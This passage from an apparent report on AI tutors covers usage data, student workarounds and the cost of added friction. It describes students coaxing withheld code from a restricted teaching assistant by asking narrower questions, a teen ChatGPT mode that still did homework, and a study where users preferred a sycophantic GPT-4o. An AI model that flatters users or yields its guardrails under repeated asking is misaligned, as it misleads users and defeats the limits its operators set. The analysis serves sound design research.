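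Pupils' low use of Khanmigo is the better reason to doubt that it contributed much. They messaged it in 9,362 of the 56,362 sessions with a mistake, usually sending about three messages.

### Sal Khan's reading of the trial

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder and chief executive, welcomed the trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He accepts that pupils used Khanmigo infrequently, but argues that the most important result is a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. He also points out that most of the comparison schools were already using other software, so the trial measures the gain over those products rather than over no software.

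The second point is fair, but Khan misdescribes the 0.14 figure, which is an estimate of the gain from a full year in the programme. Many pupils improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, and the researchers kept counting them in the grade's results. To get the estimate, they divided the second-year gain of 0.084 by the share of the time that pupils spent in the programme, about 0.6. Khan describes the result as the gain among pupils who stayed all year, but the researchers did not compare those pupils. Such a comparison would have been misleading, because the pupils who benefited most were the most likely to leave.

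The calculation also assumes that pupils stopped benefiting when they left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. Whichever figure is right, it measures the combined effect of the exercises and the chatbot, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot helped.

### Khan Academy's own figures and its redesign

Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports an average of 269,000 interactions with Khanmigo each weekday and more than 108 million since its launch. It also reports that only around 15% of students with access engage with it. The interaction counts, though large, can't show whether most students use the tutor.

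Khan Academy's 15% can't be compared directly with the 96% in Tennessee. Khan Academy doesn't define "engage" or give a period for its figure. The Tennessee figure includes anyone who sent at least one message in a school year, during sessions they had to attend.

Khan Academy decided in January 2025 to rebuild its website and tutor. According to its *Built in the Open*, about 5,100 students in five US districts tried the new version in the 2025–26 school year, and the other partner districts were due to get it in summer 2026. The students in the Tennessee trial did not use the new version.

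Khanmigo now appears within the exercises. Before a student tries a problem, it offers little more than a hint and encouragement. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and can work through the problem with the student. Khan Academy says this loosens its original rule against giving answers.

The redesign makes it easier for students to find the tutor and think of a question, but still encourages them to attempt the problem first. Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the aim was to "make productive struggle harder to sidestep". Students can still ignore the tutor, and Barshay reports that schools can turn it off.

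Barshay also reports that Khan plans to give students credit for using Khanmigo after a mistake. A second attempt made with its help would count towards a target of five correct answers. This gives students a reason to use the tutor, but they could click through the help just to collect the credit, which would raise the usage figures without making them think more. Khan Academy says it is studying whether students can solve the next problem on their own, which is a better test than usage. It reports "promising early findings" but gives no figures.

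### A reading tutor that many pupils never opened

AI tutors can go unused even when they don't withhold answers. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor, which it doesn't describe as withholding answers. In one district, 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5 had time set aside for the tutor in an after-school programme. In the other, 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3 had time set aside during the school day. The plan was for at least two 30-minute sessions a week.

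Some pupils worked alone. Others worked in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were programme staff in the first district and older pupils in the second.

| | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils working alone who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average weekly use, all pupils working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
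| Average use in a week when a pupil used it | 13.2 minutes | 25.8 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a human helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |

The weekly averages of two and five minutes are low mainly because pupils did not open the tutor in most weeks. They used it for a reasonable time in the weeks when they opened it, but on average that was only four or five weeks of a trial that lasted between 14 and 31. A designer who saw only the weekly averages might think pupils were losing interest within minutes, and try to make the sessions more entertaining.

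Pupils with a helper used the tutor more, even though conversation with the helper left only about 15 minutes of each session for it. The increase was statistically significant only in the second district. Helpers did not make pupils more likely to try the tutor even once. Reading scores did not improve, which isn't surprising, since the extra use over the whole trial was about 22 minutes per pupil in the first district and 98 minutes in the second.

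Among pupils working alone, those who used the tutor already tended to have higher scores and were less likely to receive special education, so comparing users with non-users would make the tutor look more effective than it is.

### The Arizona district where half the pupils reached the target

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a more encouraging case. In the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. Half of them solved at least two problems a week. These pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

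The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because nobody assigned pupils at random to use it more. Pupils who solved more problems may have been more motivated and might have done better anyway. Teachers also decided how much to assign. Some gave it to whole classes and others skipped it, so some pupils didn't use Goblins because their teachers never assigned it.

Whether use was high depends on the target. Goblins says two problems take about five minutes. Only 6% of pupils used the website for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software. That is close to the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such software as directed. Five minutes a week was also about the average in the second Stanford trial, where it looked like a failure against the recommended 30 minutes. But nearly half the pupils who worked alone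 in that trial never opened the tutor, so use was probably more widespread in Arizona.

Jing Liu, who led the Arizona study, suspects that pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. The tutor could also speak Spanish and six other languages. Barshay suggests that having teachers choose the problems may have helped. The study did not test these explanations, but researchers could easily test whether teacher assignment matters by randomly choosing which classes are assigned the tutor's problems.

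### Which usage figures to collect

Four figures together give a better idea of where people stop using a tool than any single figure, and a low value in each points to a different problem.

| Figure | What a low value may mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people assigned the tool who ever used it | They had no time for it, or nobody showed them how | 53% and 61% in the Stanford trials |
| Share of days or weeks with any use | They tried it and seldom returned | A third of practice days for the median Khanmigo pupil |
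| Share of suitable occasions with any use | They don't think of it, or don't want it, when it could help | 17% of sessions with a mistake |
| Share of messages with a question or reasoning | They reply without explaining much | 14.5% of messages to Khanmigo |

The third figure is the most useful and the hardest to get. A chatbot's log records only conversations, so it can't show how often students made a mistake without starting one. Oreopoulos and Low could calculate this only because they also had the exercise records. An office testing an assistant that asks questions about draft contracts would likewise need to count all the contracts staff drafted, including those they never showed the assistant.

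Each figure should cover everyone assigned the tool, including people who never opened it. The median is usually more informative than the average, which a few heavy users can raise. If a target matters, such as two problems a week, the team should set it before looking at the results. The team should also report use separately for people who started with low and high scores, because a tool can look popular even if the people it was meant for rarely use it.

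These figures are for finding out why a tool had little effect, and they can't replace a test of whether it helped.

### What disuse does not show

A tool that few people use may still work for those who do. Carly Robinson, who led the Stanford trials, said of how much pupils would need to use the tutor to benefit, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*. Her team doesn't know why pupils stayed away. Some may have found the tutor dull, while others may have had teachers who gave them something better to do. Adults can also limit use on purpose. An official in one district told LA School Report that the district was trying to reduce screen time and wanted human teachers to give extra help.

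Low use also doesn't show that people dislike friction. Pupils may avoid any schoolwork they can, and the five-percent problem affects practice software with no chatbot. The Maryland assistant gave direct answers by default, yet only about 15% of students with access used it. Khan Academy reports the same figure for a tutor that withholds answers, though the students and the definitions of use differ.

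In Tennessee, the median pupil sent Khanmigo nothing on two thirds of the days when they did practise, so avoiding schoolwork altogether can't fully explain why pupils didn't use it. One possible reason is that Khanmigo refuses to give answers. There is some support for this in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, where Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, says her students found Khanmigo frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give away the answer.

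The same article offers other explanations. Khan compares Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. Khan Academy's chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, says students aren't good at asking questions. The Tennessee pupils also had a teacher in the room, and asking the teacher may have been quicker. Some mistakes are slips that a pupil can correct without help.

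These explanations call for different changes. If pupils don't know what to ask, the tutor should start the conversation. If they are already getting help from the teacher, low use may not be a problem. To find out how much withholding answers reduces use, researchers could randomly give some pupils the same tutor, in the same place on the page, with the option to see a full solution. If pupils ignored both versions equally, withholding answers would not be the main reason for low use.

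Disuse is also different from a workaround. A pupil who ignores Khanmigo and keeps doing the exercises misses its hints but still gets the practice, while one who pastes each exercise into another chatbot misses both. Neither pupil messages Khanmigo, so its log looks the same for both. The exercise records and an unaided test can help tell them apart. A pupil who gets exercise after exercise right within seconds, then fails similar questions on paper, has probably found a workaround.

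## How users get round friction, and why

Workarounds fall into four kinds, which look very different in a tool's own records.

| Workaround | Example | What the tool's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Complying emptily | Typing filler to reach a minimum length | A completed step |
| Pressing for the answer | Asking again after each refusal | A long conversation |
| Switching the friction off | Clicking a button that shows the solution | A click |
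| Leaving | Pasting the question into another chatbot | Less use, or nothing |

A team that measures success by completed steps or by the number of messages would count the first two as engagement.

### Meeting the rule without doing the thinking

Chen and Gero expected people to pad their prompts to meet a design's 20-word minimum, so they didn't count repeated words and rejected any prompt that contained the same sentence more than three times. One participant still added long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests. Another kept pasting the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts.

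The second trick also defeats the other half of the design, which limited each reply to about half the length of the prompt. Pasting in 100 words of old chatbot text lets the user get a reply about 50 words longer. Software could look for pasted replies, but a stricter filter would also block some people who quote the chatbot for good reasons, such as asking what one of its sentences means.

Chen and Gero report each trick from only one of their 24 participants, so the study can't show how common padding is. They also recorded everyone's screen, and people who are alone and in a hurry may pad more.

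Other participants asked for shorter replies. When the reply stayed blurred unless they held down four keys, one person asked the chatbot to cut its answer to a paragraph and then to a couple of sentences, and another asked for a short set of bullets. They still had to read the reply and write their own paragraph, so they were adapting to the friction more than evading it, although a shorter reply contains less reasoning to check.

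Empty compliance can also happen at work when programmers use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands. An agent may ask a programmer to approve steps before it takes them. A programmer who approves every request without reading it has followed the rule, and the log shows human approval throughout. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. To test whether programmers are reading the requests, a team could occasionally insert a harmless one that a careful reader would refuse, and see whether programmers approve these more often as they gain experience.

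### Asking again until the tool gives in

Some pupils asked Khanmigo for the answer outright. Students can also get most of a solution by asking narrower and narrower questions. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants* (Kapoor, Denny and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one conversation with an assistant that helped students in a programming course but was instructed not to write any code.

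A student asked the assistant for a function that tests whether a number is prime, and it refused. The student then asked how to check for a prime, and it explained that you try dividing the number by each integer from 2 up to its square root. When the student asked what the "if" statement should look like, the assistant corrected the limit of the loop and said which values to return. After three messages, the student had a description of nearly the whole function.

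It's hard to say whether this was a workaround. The last reply seems to correct a loop the student had already written, so the student may have been working through the problem properly. The exercise also told students to begin by asking the assistant for the code, so software that counted such requests as attempts to cheat would have flagged students who were following instructions.

Human tutors give in too. Kapoor and colleagues cite interviews in which teaching assistants admitted giving away solutions when many students were waiting, because it was quicker. An AI tutor has no queue, but it may not follow its instructions every time. If a tutor withholds the solution 90% of the time and each request is independent, a student who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). In practice, a model that has refused once may be more or less likely to refuse again,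 so designers should test whole conversations rather than single requests.

### ChatGPT's study mode and its off switch

Most users of ChatGPT's study mode do not need to press it for an answer, because they can switch it on and off during a conversation. OpenAI presented this as flexibility. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (July 2025) announced the mode as an alternative to quick answers. The mode uses guiding questions, hints and short quizzes. At launch it ran on special instructions to the ordinary model, and OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour.

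In May 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick said study mode seemed to have disappeared, and OpenAI replied that typing "/study" or "/learn" still worked, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026). By November 2026 the mode was available on all plans and with all models. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that people turn it on from a menu or by typing "@study". On a computer, they turn it off by deleting the word "Study" from the message box.

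Some users get answers without switching study mode off. The same help page warns that the mode may sometimes answer directly, and suggests asking for hints instead. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces*, a tester asked for help with calculus and got the equivalent of two pages of dense textbook prose. The mode worked better when the tester told it to slow down, but a student who wants a quick answer is unlikely to do that.

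OpenAI has since tried to make study mode harder for younger users to avoid. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that the company applies automatically to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. This version can detect when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and steer them towards study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Study Hours", during which study mode is on by default. OpenAI says its early evaluation of such tools found promising gains in student performance, but the announcement gives no figures.

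Two months later, a columnist reported in The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026) that the teen version would still do a user's homework. The reminders therefore don't reliably stop this, though one person's conversations can't show how often it happens.

The schedule also has gaps. Study Hours apply only to new, regular conversations, so a teenager could presumably avoid them by continuing an earlier chat. They don't cover Projects (folders of related chats) or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). Administrators of some school and university accounts can require study mode, which removes the control for it, but that requirement doesn't cover Projects or GPTs either.

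In November 2026, Microsoft announced in *Lock Copilot Chat to just Study and Learn Agent's tutoring mode* that a forthcoming setting would restrict its chatbot to tutoring, and said customers had asked for it. The setting would prevent students from switching the friction off, but they could still open another chatbot.

### Who clicked "See Solution"

Kapoor and colleagues added a "See Solution" option to their assistant so that they could count the students who chose it. Once students had started a chat, they could click it to get finished code with an explanation. The study covered one weekly lab in a first-year programming course in Australasia in the second half of 2024, and 885 of the 1,034 enrolled students took part.

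Students had three exercises: write the prime-number function, fix a function that looks for repeated values in a list, and fix one that adds up the numbers around a cell in a grid. Teachers told them that there was no penalty for using the button and that they were welcome to use the code it gave them.

Half the students (440) clicked it on at least one exercise, and 122 clicked it on all three. The researchers also divided the class into quarters by their average marks in three supervised paper exams.

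| Exam results | Never clicked | Clicked on all three exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 48% | 19% |
| Second quarter | 46% | 16% |
| Third quarter | 49% | 12% |
| Highest quarter | 58% | 9% |

The weakest students were twice as likely as the strongest to click on every exercise. But students in the bottom three quartiles were almost equally likely to click at least once, so struggling students were not the only ones who clicked.

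Students who clicked on all three exercises averaged 66 in the exams, compared with 73 for those who never clicked. This doesn't show that the solutions harmed them. Three exercises in one week could hardly lower an exam average by seven points, and students who find programming hard have more reason to ask for a solution.

Weaker students clicked the button closer to the deadline because they did more of their work then. Students in the lowest quarter made 52% of their clicks on the day of the deadline, and they also submitted or tested 52% of their code that day. For the highest quarter, the figures were 8% and 11%.

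About half of the students used the button, whichever day they started. The share was 35% among those who started on the first full day and 50% among those who started on the last day, but the differences between days were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.55).

How often students asked for a solution depended more on the exercise than on the day. About 39% asked for one to the prime-number exercise and 38% for the grid, but only 17% for the list of repeated values, where the error was a single wrong starting number. Only the prime-number exercise told students to ask the assistant for code, which it then refused to provide. That refusal may have led some of them to press the button straight away.

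Of the 885 students, 839 wrote down why they had or hadn't looked at the solution. The most common reasons for looking were being stuck and wanting to check their work. Others mentioned time, curiosity or laziness. Students who hadn't looked said they learned more by working the problem out, or that the hints were enough. Some felt that looking was cheating, even though their teachers had allowed it. One researcher sorted the answers, and the paper doesn't report how many students gave each reason.

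Many clicks were not workarounds. Of the 440 students who used the button, 37 had at least one exercise where they first clicked it after their own code had passed all the tests. Others said they had tried for some time or asked the chatbot several questions before clicking. The 50% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of students who used the button to avoid thinking, and the true share could be much lower.

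### How often people leave for another tool

Designers mention leaving for another tool more readily than any other workaround, but it is the one they can observe least often. Kapoor and colleagues warn that students who find guardrails too strict may turn to ChatGPT, but they recorded only what happened in their own tool. The course discouraged students from using unrestricted chatbots, so even a survey might have undercounted how often they did.

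Other studies also give little evidence of whether users go elsewhere for answers. Khanmigo's records can't show whether pupils who gave up on it went to another chatbot, and students in the Turkish trial couldn't open other websites. One of the few direct observations comes from Azimi's labs, where students looked at classmates' screens, but it doesn't show how common this is.

Users can easily leave a tool that adds friction. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion in October 2026, so many people who meet friction in one tool already know another without it. This is a reason to expect users to leave, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

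This can happen at work too. Suppose a company's approved assistant asks staff several questions before it will draft a contract, and an employee switches to a personal chatbot account on a phone. The company's log shows only that the employee has stopped asking the assistant for help, so the company can't tell whether the employee is drafting alone, asking a colleague, or sending confidential text to a service it doesn't know about.

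Researchers can follow consenting users across tools, for instance with a browser extension like the one Yazan and colleagues used. But many people may refuse to install one, and an extension on a laptop can't record what someone does on a phone.

A designer could also detect indirectly whether users are leaving for other tools by letting a randomly chosen half of them turn the guardrails off. If strict guardrails drive people away, users without that option should use the tool less than those with it but hand in just as much finished work. Another possible sign is a complete program that arrives in one piece and passes every test on the first run. It may have come from another chatbot, though some students prefer to write code in a different editor.

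This is also the main argument for making guardrails optional. Kapoor and colleagues designed their switch partly because teachers can see when students click it and learn from that, but learn nothing when a student leaves. But every student in their study had the switch, so the study can't show that it kept anyone from leaving. Comparing it with an earlier study that had similar exercises and compulsory guardrails wouldn't settle the question, because the earlier tool gave a single reply instead of holding a conversation.

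### Deadlines and present bias

Students often blame a lack of time. One student handing in the lab late told Kapoor and colleagues that without the deadline they would have tried the exercise before looking. The researchers also cite interviews in which students under deadline pressure cared more about finishing a task than mastering it.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that students who started days early used the button about as often as those who started on the last day. The start date may be a poor measure of time pressure, since someone who begins four days early may have only an hour free that week. Or students may have cited deadlines because that sounds more respectable than not feeling like doing the work. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a random half of the class an extra week and comparing how often each half used the button.

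Present bias would also explain why the start date mattered so little. It means giving more weight to immediate effort and benefits than to later ones. For example, an exercise might take a student 30 minutes one evening and save her 45 minutes of revision the next month. A week beforehand, both the effort and the saving are in the future, so she plans to do the work. On the evening itself, she counts each future minute as worth only 60% of a present one. The saving now feels like 27 minutes, less than the 30 she would spend, so she clicks for the solution.

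The same thing happens whenever the effort is required immediately, whether the deadline is tomorrow or next week. One student in the course seemed to recognise this and asked the researchers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Study Hours could help a teenager with the same problem by letting them choose on Sunday how ChatGPT will behave on Thursday evening.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't test for present bias, and students who click for the solution may value the practice less than their teachers do. A designer can check by asking users at the start of the week whether they want a solution button, then giving everyone the button. If many decline it and then click it, their behaviour conflicts with their plans. If they ask for it and then use it, they probably meant to.

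### Friction that doesn't fit the task

People also avoid friction that gives them little in return. With Chen and Gero's long-prompt design, one participant complained that giving 100 words to get 50 back was "not a good trade-off". With the 15-second view, the reply disappeared before another participant had finished reading it, and they called having to reopen it "a waste of time".

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, average frustration rose by about 7.6 points with the long prompt, 7.5 with the 15-second view and only 2.3 when people wrote a tentative answer first. Writing a tentative answer earned people feedback for their effort, but it helped their memory of the text least, so designers can't assume the least frustrating friction is the best. Both people who used padding tricks did so with the long prompt. This fits the idea that frustration leads to workarounds, but two people are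 too few to test it.

Sometimes users may be avoiding poor help rather than friction. Kapoor and colleagues didn't give the text of each exercise to the version of their assistant that offered hints, because they wanted students to practise describing a problem. The version behind the "See Solution" button did get the text, so students may have clicked it to get help based on the exercise text. Researchers would have to give both versions the same information to measure how much people dislike the friction itself.

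### What people choose when one AI agrees and another objects

A tool that questions its users also has to compete with sycophantic AI, which affirms users' views whether or not those views deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to both.

The longest of their experiments lasted three weeks and included 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to a comparison group with no AI. One version agreed with and supported the user, a neutral one offered several perspectives, and a challenging one questioned the user's views and made counterarguments. People had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might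 be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

People felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to either of the others, found it more helpful, and were more inclined to act on its advice. Their willingness to act on it points to a risk of overreliance, because many of the plans they discussed were questionable. Yet in a separate experiment with 391 people, a sycophantic AI was no better than a neutral one at giving practical advice and new perspectives, even in users' own ratings.

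The preference also affected where people wanted to go for advice. The gap between their inclination to ask close friends and family and their inclination to ask the AI was slightly narrower with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People who used the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people.

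The trial didn't let anyone choose or change their AI, so it can't show that people will abandon a challenging one. About 16% of the participants with an AI failed to complete all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the three versions. People will evidently put up with disagreement for three weeks when researchers pay them to finish, but they might not when they can easily switch to an agreeable chatbot.

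Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran another experiment in which 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The two groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

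Each of those conversations lasted only three turns, so the result reflects first impressions. Nearly half of the participants also chose one of the less agreeable versions. To learn what people come to prefer, researchers could let everyone in a three-week trial switch versions at the end and count how many leave the challenging one. Preferences may also depend on the subject. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want sympathy, while a student preparing for an exam has more reason to want objections.

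### Misjudging what helps, and who pays for the tool

Students in both the Turkish and the Berlin trials misjudged which kind of help was good for them. If people miss the benefit of friction, or see one that isn't there, their choices are a poor guide to what works. They also don't always choose what they say they want. Kapoor and colleagues note that students in earlier research said they preferred to reach a solution themselves, but half of this class used the button.

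When users judge a tool by how easy it feels, a vendor that adds friction may lose them to a rival. Users notice the extra effort at once, but the benefits, such as a better exam result or an avoided error, come later, and users may not connect them with the tool. Each vendor therefore has a reason to keep its product easy, even if most of its users would learn more from a harder one.

The products released so far suggest that vendors resolve this by offering friction without insisting on it. OpenAI lets most users switch study mode off, and Microsoft is preparing its lock because customers asked for one. Those customers are probably schools, which choose software for other people to use. Schools may want strict guardrails because they are responsible for results, while the students who have to use them want a way round them. The two companies' announcements show demand for friction, at least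 among buyers who won't experience it themselves, but they can't establish how the whole market works.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues conclude that giving users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, because many will choose the agreeable one. They would prefer developers to make the models less sycophantic to begin with. One developer could remove the agreeable option from its own product this way, but the approach would work across the market only if other developers did the same.

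### When getting round friction is reasonable

Many workarounds are sensible, though designers tend to treat them as failures of self-control. By the cost-benefit account, people should skip a step that takes more time or effort than it is worth. The three exercises in the study by Kapoor's team together counted for 0.1% of the course grade. A student with an hour left and a much larger assignment due the same night would be right to take the solution and spend the hour on the other work.

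Seeing an answer can also be a good way to learn. One student in the course understood the first two exercises and used the button only for the third, because they didn't know how to check the edges of a grid. Another worked backwards from the finished code. Both got something like a worked example. Early open access to a tutor also helped the students in Berlin. A guardrail that treats every request for an answer as cheating would have stopped these students from learning in a way that may have suited them.

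Friction can also waste the time of people who don't need it. One participant facing Chen and Gero's 15-second view gave up on the chatbot's text and reported, "I just wrote it myself." The tool's log would show a user who had stopped engaging, even though the participant had done the thinking the friction was meant to encourage.

Skipping the friction is harder to defend when someone else is harmed by the mistake. A clerk who skips a check on a benefits claim saves a minute, but a missed error can leave the claimant without money they are owed. It is also harder to defend when the purpose of the work was to learn, as with a student who clicks through to the solution of every exercise and then can't write a loop in the exam. The student may believe that skipping the exercises was reasonable, because the effect of the missed practice shows up only later. A short unaided test the following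 week would distinguish this student from one who looked at a single solution and learned from it, even though both clicked the same button.

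## Deciding where to add friction and how to keep users

Users who skip friction are sometimes right that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A designer can check this before launch by estimating how much time the friction takes, how many errors it prevents and how many users it drives away.

### What it costs to avoid one wrong answer

Suppose a company adds 30 seconds of friction to each of 1,000 decisions, and overreliance falls from 70% to 40% in a trial. The friction takes 500 minutes in total however often the AI is wrong, but its benefit depends heavily on the AI's error rate.

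| | AI wrong on 20% of decisions | AI wrong on 2% of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
| Accepted without friction | 140 | 14 |
| Accepted with friction | 80 | 8 |
| Wrong acceptances avoided | 60 | 6 |
| Time spent per wrong acceptance avoided | 8.3 minutes | 83 minutes |

For other cases, the last row comes from a short formula:

- Time per wrong acceptance avoided = friction per decision ÷ (AI's error rate × fall in overreliance)

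The company then compares that time with the harm an accepted error causes. If an error takes 15 minutes to fix, the friction is worthwhile when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but not when it is wrong 2% of the time. Rare errors can still justify friction if they are serious. For example, a payment to the wrong account could easily cost more than 83 minutes of work.

If people who reject a wrong answer find the right one only 60% of the time, correcting each error takes about 14 minutes with the worse AI and 139 minutes with the better one. If underreliance also rises from 5% to 12.5%, people using the better AI will reject about 74 more right answers while accepting six fewer wrong ones.

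The calculation doesn't suit someone who is trying to learn, because the effort is part of what they came for. For a learner, the designer should compare the extra time with the gain on an unaided test. Ten minutes spent on friction should teach more than ten extra minutes of ordinary practice.

Friction belongs where errors are likely or costly, or where the user wants to learn. Elsewhere, it will usually take more time than it saves.

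### What happens when people leave

Suppose some users switch to another chatbot that is wrong just as often, and accept 80% of its wrong answers. The next table uses the AI that is wrong on 20% of decisions.

| Share of users who leave | Average overreliance, everyone | Wrong acceptances avoided | Time spent per wrong acceptance avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60 | 8.3 minutes |
| A quarter | 50% | 40 | 9.4 minutes |
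| Half | 60% | 20 | 12.5 minutes |
| Three quarters | 70% | 0 | – |

Once three quarters of users have left, average overreliance is back at 70%, and those who stayed still spend 30 seconds on every decision.

The break-even point depends on what users do after they leave. If they accept every wrong answer elsewhere, the gain is gone when half have left. If they overrely only as much as they did before the friction, some gain remains until the last user leaves. A company that doesn't know how much departed users overrely can repeat the calculation with several rates.

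The 40% figure could also mislead if it covers only the people who stayed, who may have been more careful to begin with.

### Adding friction only when it is needed

Interrupting people less often takes less of their time and gives them less reason to leave. It may also keep them more alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that review can become habitual, and now lets the agent work for longer without interruption by default.

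Whether approval requests are worth reading depends on what the refusals prevent, not only on how often users approve. If each request takes five seconds, 100 requests take about eight minutes and lead to three refusals, or less than three minutes per refusal. That is worth the time if a refusal saves a customer database, but not if it only blocks a harmless command. A designer can list the actions that are hard to undo and ask for approval only for those.

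Another approach is to add friction when the model is unsure. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions. Selective abstention hides the prediction, while selective friction shows it with a yellow warning flag. Both measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one of two outcomes a probability of p, the entropy is:

- H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

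Entropy is 0 when the model gives one outcome a probability of 100% and 1 when it gives both outcomes 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, the system flags predictions when the probability of either outcome is between about 32% and 68%. A lower threshold flags more predictions and adds more friction.

This rule can affect some groups more than others. A lender's model may be less certain about people with short credit histories, so it might flag 10% of applicants from one group for extra checks and 40% from another, even if both groups repay equally well. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that both approaches risk unlawful discrimination in the UK, but that selective friction is easier to defend because the person deciding still sees the prediction. They analyse only the law and leave open whether the flags improve decisions.

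Uncertainty is harder to use as a trigger with language models. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, cites evidence that these models rarely express doubt unprompted and are strongly overconfident when asked how sure they are. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence, which they found more reliable than asking the model. But this method takes about ten times as much computing, and it misses errors that the model makes every time.

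Srinivasan and Thomason's main idea was to respond to the user's trust rather than the model's uncertainty. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed 30 fictional patients. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

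In one experiment, people answering science questions had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer whenever their trust was above 8. The wait reduced overreliance and improved accuracy at those moments. In another, the AI explained why its answer might be wrong. These explanations helped more when given only at moments of high trust than when given every time, possibly because of alert fatigue.

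The evidence for timing the pause is weaker. No group had to pause every time, so the experiment can't show that a selective pause works better than a constant one. Each group had only 30 people. The researchers compared only moments when people reported high trust, and the pauses could have changed who reported high trust later.

A product would also have to find out how much each user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from how the session unfolded, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Asking users about their trust after every answer would itself add friction.

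An assistant can also save users effort by sometimes giving no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group got advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and the AI gave that group no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two.

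On those last two decisions, the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted the advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes given no advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. The others accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes given none (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether the confident group would also have accepted more wrong advice. The groups also differed in more than how often the AI spoke. Where it stayed silent for one group, it told the other to choose a particular good option, even if they had already picked an equally good one, which could have annoyed people who were confident in their choice. Still, the result suggests that experienced users may be more receptive to an assistant that interrupts them less.

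Adding friction on some topics can also reduce AI use on others. In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, people avoided the AI even on a topic without the extra click.

### Giving users a switch, or a reward for learning

Optional guardrails let people who don't need friction turn it off instead of leaving, but they let everyone else turn it off too. A designer could delay the switch so that turning friction off takes effect the next day. Users could still opt out, but not in the middle of a hard exercise. To test this, a school could give half its students an immediate switch and half a delayed one, then compare the two groups' unaided test results and how many students in each stopped using the tool.

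Another approach is to reward people for what they can do without the AI. They would then have much less reason to look for a workaround, since they would gain nothing by copying an answer. The three-in-a-row rule in Tennessee was similar, but it rewarded right answers during practice, when half the pupils had the tutor's help. In Berlin, every group earned the same money for right answers on the unaided test, so the trial didn't test the effect of the reward.

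In a simple, direct test, a teacher could give half the classes credit for homework and the other half the same credit for a five-minute quiz taken without AI. Both halves would have the same chatbot for homework. If the quiz classes copied fewer answers and did better on the final exam, the school might not need to restrict the chatbot.

### Using the tool with a teacher

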